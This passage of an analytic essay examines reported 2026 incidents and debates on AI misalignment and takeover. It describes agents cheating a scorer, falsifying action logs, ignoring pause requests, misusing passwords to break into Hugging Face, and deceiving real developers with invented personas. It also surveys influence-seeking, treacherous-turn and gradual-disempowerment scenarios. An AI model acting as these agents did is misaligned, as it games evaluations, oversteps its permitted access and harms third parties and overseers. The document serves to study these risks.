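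Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving their tasks. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their method as well as their answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. They used AI tools to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

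- Information about the scorer, or access to it: 97
- Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts: 89
- Shared computers or passwords: 66
- Seeing what turned up: 44
- Helping other agents: 21

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced these labels. The investigators had no time to check them closely, and they warn that the model's descriptions of the agents may be too charitable.

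The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer didn't check which method an agent had used, so agents that already had their flags gained nothing from the attack. This mistake doesn't show that the agents were weakly rational, because a perfectly rational agent can also have false beliefs. Their other behaviour is better evidence of weak rationality.

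### Different tasks, one obstacle

The agents started with separate tasks and no common goal, but they all needed a pass from the same scorer, so anything one agent learned about it could help the rest. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. OpenAI reports that some agents also stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began gathering access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group.

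One reassuring argument in the dispute over scattered errors was that copies of an AI with different unintended goals would struggle to combine against people. These agents had different tasks, yet hundreds of them combined within three days because they needed the same thing. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents were also inclined to help one another, which OpenAI thinks came from training in which models worked in teams. Copies with directly conflicting goals might have cooperated less readily.

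### Sacrifice and refusal

Many of these agents behaved in ways that an agent that cared only about passing its own task would not. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The experiment would lose 0.02 expected passes if the agent counts only its own, but gain 300 × 0.01 − 0.02 = 2.98 if it counts every agent's pass equally.

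The agents wavered between these two ways of counting. One promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and appears to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to keep its word. A different agent prepared an experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

Shifting goals like these are a form of weak rationality that should make a paperclip catastrophe less likely. The agents that volunteered to end their own runs were not resisting shutdown, but their sacrifices helped the group continue, so the project did not depend on any particular agent aiming to survive.

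The agents were also often disorganised, and OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Many wanted to falsify the records of their actions to fool the scorer. Yet they showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, even though they openly discussed cheating there and a scorer with the full record could have read it.

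One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes others that called it unethical and left. Another agent kept using passwords it had no right to, but it would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected appears to be the one that first found a way into Hugging Face's systems.

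Carlsmith hopes that inhibitions like these, against using certain means, will keep AIs with strange motives from seizing power. They stopped the email but did little to stop the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

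It is unclear why a few agents refused when others running the same model went ahead. Such inconsistency protects people if the plan needs every agent to cooperate or if an agent that refuses raises the alarm, but neither was true here.

### How much planning the harm needed

The agents did some long-range planning. One agent with a large budget divided up the work of fooling the scorer and sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and traced work given to nine of them back to this one. But the coordinating agent did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, which developed as agents reacted to one another's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues report that many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

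Sharing discoveries also protected the group from its members' mistakes. Suppose 700 agents are looking for the next step in an attack, and each has only a 1% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%,

and that agent can then tell the others. A group like this would complete 20 such steps in a row about 98% of the time, whereas a single agent with the same ability would almost never complete two. Real copies of a model share many blind spots, so their chances are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, the compounding of errors offers much less protection against a group that pools its successes, and a group can do harm that none of its members planned, as human institutions sometimes do.

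The agents also did not have to keep their project going for long against determined opposition. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July. Its staff had seen agents using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The intrusion therefore shows that weakly rational agents can do harm when nobody is watching closely, but it provides less evidence about whether they could succeed against people trying to stop them.

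### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

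An 8% rate may sound low, but it adds up quickly. If each run independently had the same chance of going wrong, the probability of at least one such incident in 50 runs would be

1 − (112/122)^50 ≈ 0.986,

or about 99%. An agent that behaves well on 92% of occasions would therefore almost certainly misbehave if people used it often enough.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the runs differed from each other and were not independent. Nearly all the trouble came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

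| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance of at least one in 50 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 77% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | too few runs to estimate |

One agent also left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so misbehaviour in one run could make it more likely in the next.

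The rate is an even weaker guide to how models behave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous activity and given the agents open access to the internet. It had also asked them to break into a network, which few customers ask for. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for.

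Safeguards could make such incidents much rarer. In a separate test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it gives customers. If AISI's 8% rate fell by a factor of 100, the chance of at least one incident in 50 runs would be about 4%, but we would still expect about eight incidents in 10,000 runs. Nobody knows whether the rate would fall that far, because OpenAI's figure comes from a different test.

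### A newer model in a simulation

AISI then built simulations to look for the same behaviour without endangering anyone. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

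AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the agent to named local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on outside software. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The main weakness of these results is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

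Another test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be right if the tests created different incentives to misbehave. The conflicting rankings make it hard to say that newer models are simply becoming better or worse behaved, and they fit other evidence that the models' behaviour depends heavily on context.

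Their ability is increasing. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) described a test on a better-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were told to break in, so the test doesn't show whether they would do it uninvited, but it does show that they can stick to one task for a long time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas the software tasks in the "hot mess" experiments lasted an hour at most. The network had no security staff responding to the attack, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

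### Misalignment or accident?

The July events can be read as accidents caused by faulty tests and loose instructions. OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face intrusion "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents coincided. AISI found that mistakes in some of its prompts had led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going outside it. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the internet.

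Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". If they are right that the harm was unintended, sounder tests and clearer instructions should prevent most such incidents.

The other reading is that the agents were pursuing an end their developers did not intend, which makes this an alignment failure even though they pursued it erratically. A malfunctioning device doesn't look for another way when it is blocked, but OpenAI's agents kept finding new ways to get a passing score they had not earned, and many of them knew this was off limits. Impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI reports that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the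 challenge as intended.

The behaviour has also occurred at other times. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested on its security challenges tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating during training, and had done so more as training went on. Rewarding cheating is the sort of reward misspecification that can make a model err consistently.

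How we classify some of these cases depends on what the agents believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the AISI agent's reasoning that the website hosting the software project was probably "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test. If so, its behaviour was partly due to a factual mistake, and a better-informed agent might have stopped. It is harder to excuse the agents that attacked Hugging Face in this way, because some of them wrote in their reasoning that they didn't have permission to attack the company's systems.

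The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison suits agents that do what someone asked by means that person would never have accepted. It is also consistent with both explanations, because a careless wish and an unscrupulous genie can both contribute to the problem.

On balance, the evidence for an alignment failure is strong in the Hugging Face case and weaker in AISI's. The faulty tests gave the agents an opportunity and a reason to cheat, but they don't explain why so many cheated when they could have stopped, as a few did. The harm was limited, and Sohl-Dickstein could fairly say that what happened looks more like the industrial accidents he predicted than the start of a takeover. It fits less well with his idea that incoherent AIs will fail in scattered ways, because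 hundreds of agents made the same wrong choice and kept up their joint project for days.

The right remedy depends on which of the two readings is correct. Better isolation and monitoring would help in either case, but if training has taught models to cheat whenever they get stuck, they will still be inclined to cheat on the next test after one is fixed. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed investigations that could help settle which reading is correct. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes remove its causes. They would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question that OpenAI and the investigators left out of the August inquiry.

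## People, companies and states: powerful actors that are only weakly rational

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were disorganised, but they still did harm. Inconsistent people have held power, and done harm with it, for much longer and on a much larger scale, so weak rationality does not make an actor harmless.

### Inconsistent and in charge

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group was offered the same two responses, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that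 all 600 would. In the second group, 78% chose the gamble.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found another inconsistency ten years earlier. Many people would rather have a likely small win than an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5. A trader could sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The person would end up with no bet and $1 less, much like the trader with circular preferences over fruit.

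People's preferences also change with time. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, they will want the $100 instead.

People are only weakly rational, but they have still displaced other species. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around the thirteenth century and hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. They didn't need a consistent plan to eliminate the moa, only a desire for food and enough skill to catch the birds.

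For AI, this implies that an actor must be more competent than others to override their interests, but doesn't need to be very consistent. In the forum debate about the "hot mess" experiments, one participant compared humanity to an ant colony beside a more capable neighbour. If the neighbour has any views about what the land should be like, the ants' preferences will soon stop mattering, even if the neighbour builds a patio one year and digs it up the next.

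A capable agent may also find that removing its inconsistencies is not worth the effort, though another participant thought the effort would be more worthwhile for agents with more open-ended goals.

But competence and consistency are related. A third writer argued that complicated tasks require coherence, whatever sort of mind carries them out. A road through the anthill will never open if the builders change the route every week. The builders can still be bored or about to resign, because contracts and drawings keep the project on course. Similarly, an AI with shifting goals might complete a long task if the software around it kept returning it to the same plan. The comparison with people therefore supports the conclusion that a harmful project has to be consistent enough to succeed, but the actors behind it can be much less consistent.

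### How far the comparison holds

Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and coordination, and much less from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. So it would be a mistake to expect an AI slightly smarter than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, and adding one genius would not have cut that to an afternoon.

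Grace also notes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. She guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, which would give them much of what made humans powerful. But the AIs' power would also depend on whether people paid them, trusted them and let them own things.

The comparison with ants is also weak because people build AIs and can retrain them or switch them off, at least until an AI is able to prevent it, whereas ants have no such power over humans. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity's position will be as hopeless as the ants', but it depends on people keeping those controls and using them in time.

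Companies are a closer comparison, because people create them for a purpose and try to regulate them. They make decisions slowly, which gives courts, journalists and competitors time to react. Staff can refuse orders or leak documents, and judges can fine a company or break it up. An AI could act much faster and would not need cooperative staff, which strengthens the inference from companies to AI. If companies can do serious harm despite being slow and relying on staff who may object, an AI could do more.

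An AI can also be copied, and its copies may share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 copies each run one of a country's power stations, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten stations will fail, and the others can probably cover for them. If the copies share a flaw, all 1,000 have a 1% chance of failing together. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but only the shared flaw creates a serious risk of a national blackout. Shared flaws do have one safety advantage, because engineers who find a fault in one copy know to look for it in the rest.

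Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect more capable AIs to be more dangerous. They are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, people will use them more and give them more access, and they will find it easier to gain power. Of these, only strategic deception clearly requires an AI to keep to an aim. The article's guess is that, without special precautions, AIs that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. For AIs just able to automate that research completely, the equivalent chance is 25%, though the article calls these numbers very uncertain.

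### Do companies prove too much?

Grace uses companies to argue that the standard case for AI risk proves too much. That case is roughly that advanced AIs will pursue goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and their superior abilities will let them take control of the future. She replaces "AI" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals, maximising revenue is different from making people's lives go well, and a large company can do things that no individual can. The same reasoning therefore implies that companies will take control of the future. Yet most people think society can contain the harm companies do, and don't regard it as a threat to human survival.

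Grace anticipates the reply that companies do not take over because they are made of people, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough. She answers that the argument for AI risk should then mention whichever of these makes the difference. If coherence does, her example supports the critics who think a catastrophe requires a strongly rational agent. But the fact that companies are made of people seems a better explanation, because a company that set out to harm everyone would lose its staff and customers, however coherent its board was.

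Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. For example, the argument could include the claim that AIs may become more capable than all human organisations together and may not need human cooperation. No company has met either condition.

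Another reply is that governments are a better comparison than companies. One forum writer points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, so we should expect them to pose larger risks. States have killed millions of their own citizens, and a few have enough nuclear weapons to kill much of humanity. They became that dangerous without needing a single, consistent goal. But humanity has survived them so far, so Grace's argument still has some force.

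### Getting what people can measure

Some harms from AI may not require any single agent that seeks power. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how one could arise because some goals are easier to measure than others. An AI that has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether to vote for her is harder, because there is no quick way to check whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task.

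Suppose a police force uses an AI to reduce the 1,000 complaints it receives each month. Better patrols would prevent 100 of them, while a more confusing complaints form would prevent 300. An AI that tries both and keeps whichever prevents more complaints will choose the form, even without long-range plans or complete preferences.

For a while, people can notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano thinks that society will eventually become too complicated for them to do this unaided. They will have to use AI to correct the other AIs, and they will judge that AI by something easy to measure too. He expects companies to profit increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money will have advisers who convince them that they are succeeding. Some states may slow down, but they will fall behind economically and militarily. There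 may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong.

Christiano's other scenario does involve AIs that seek influence. Training keeps the systems that score well, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to score well because that helps it get influence. If developers test for good behaviour, they may favour the AIs that are best at appearing to behave well. These AIs could be useful for years, but some might stop cooperating during a war, a major cyberattack or a natural disaster, and their failures could make other automated systems fail. By that time, people might depend on the systems too heavily to recover.

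Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He is somewhat reassured because training changes systems gradually, so an AI might be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Like a treacherous turn, this scenario requires considerable consistency, so less consistent AIs would probably give some warning. But Christiano fears that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

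### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if every AI followed its own instructions. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could remove this dependence as follows:

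1. AI labour becomes cheaper than human labour. Companies can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power, and the copies never need rest. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less, so they have less to spend and less influence over what companies produce.
3. States collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages. Like states that live on oil revenue, they have less reason to listen to their citizens.
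4. Governments automate their police and armies, which removes the officers and soldiers who might have refused an order. Better surveillance also makes protests easier to prevent.
5. Companies and states use their growing power to weaken the remaining protections, much as the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes.

Some invented numbers illustrate the third step. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A new policy would lower wages by a tenth but bring in extra tax from AI companies worth 2% of revenue. The state would lose 8% and gain 2%, so it has a financial reason to reject the policy. If wage taxes supplied only 5% of its revenue, it would lose 0.5% and gain 2%. It would then have a financial reason to adopt a policy that harms workers, even if its officials were as honest as before.

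Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but this limit would disappear if AIs could spread it without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also think the obvious remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

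In the milder version of this future, people become richer but lose their influence over how society develops. In the more extreme version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many people can't afford what they need to live.

### Would anyone remain in charge?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the companies. If AIs earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. This would make a small number of people extremely powerful, but it would not disempower everyone. Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would compete until they lost control, since they could ask truthful AIs where their decisions were leading. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each about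 ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI.

He thinks the argument is more convincing if AIs are somewhat misaligned, for instance if they flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. He compares this version to Christiano's gradual scenario but questions whether it could last, because millions of very capable AIs would be working on alignment for years. They might solve the problem if they were fairly well aligned, and if they were badly aligned, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. People would also have time to see the problem developing and respond.

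Another critic argued in a forum discussion that self-interest would keep some people in control, because shareholders and board members would vote to retain their power. One defender of Kulveit and colleagues answered with a model in which two teams compete, each made up of people and an AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender expected team A to win and its people to lose control. Who is right depends largely on how much human control slows a team down. If it makes team B 1% slower, other advantages could easily make up for it, but if an AI can decide in seconds what takes people a week, team B will struggle.

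The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects people to keep voluntarily giving AIs more power even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer. Davidson doubts that handing over decisions would always be bad, since a well-aligned AI might make better decisions than selfish or incompetent people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as too passive, because it describes pressures that reinforce one another but says little about those that could reverse the process, such as strikes and political movements. He gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and notes that skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects outcomes to vary by place,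 since the European Union's worker protections might soften job losses and China's government might control AI more tightly.

Kulveit and colleagues think automated security forces could make resistance ineffective. Their argument is weaker for the early stages, when states still need human police and taxpayers. But Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance makes an uninterrupted loss of human power less likely, but people would probably have to organise before losing most of their economic influence.

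### Which of these harms are alignment risks?

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" broadly, for how far any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. Alignment risk in the narrower sense is the risk that an AI will do serious harm by acting on ends that its developers or users did not intend.

Christiano's influence-seeking AIs clearly meet that definition. So does the police AI, if the force wanted less crime and the AI pursued fewer complaints instead. If the police chief wanted complaints to disappear and didn't care how, the AI did what its user intended. The public suffers in both cases, but in the second the chief is at fault.

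Many of the harms in *Gradual Disempowerment* are not alignment risks in this sense. A company may ask an AI to do its accounts and then dismiss its accountants, and a government may use an obedient AI to break up protests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. But an outcome can be unintended even if no AI has an unintended goal, just as drivers can cause a traffic jam while each follows the correct route home.

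Davidson finds a mixed version more convincing, in which AIs mislead the people they are supposed to advise and those people therefore fail to protect their own interests. Alignment risk then contributes to the harm even though no AI is trying to take over. Better alignment would give people more honest warnings, but companies would still have a reason to replace their staff, and governments would still have a reason to stop listening to people whose taxes they no longer need.
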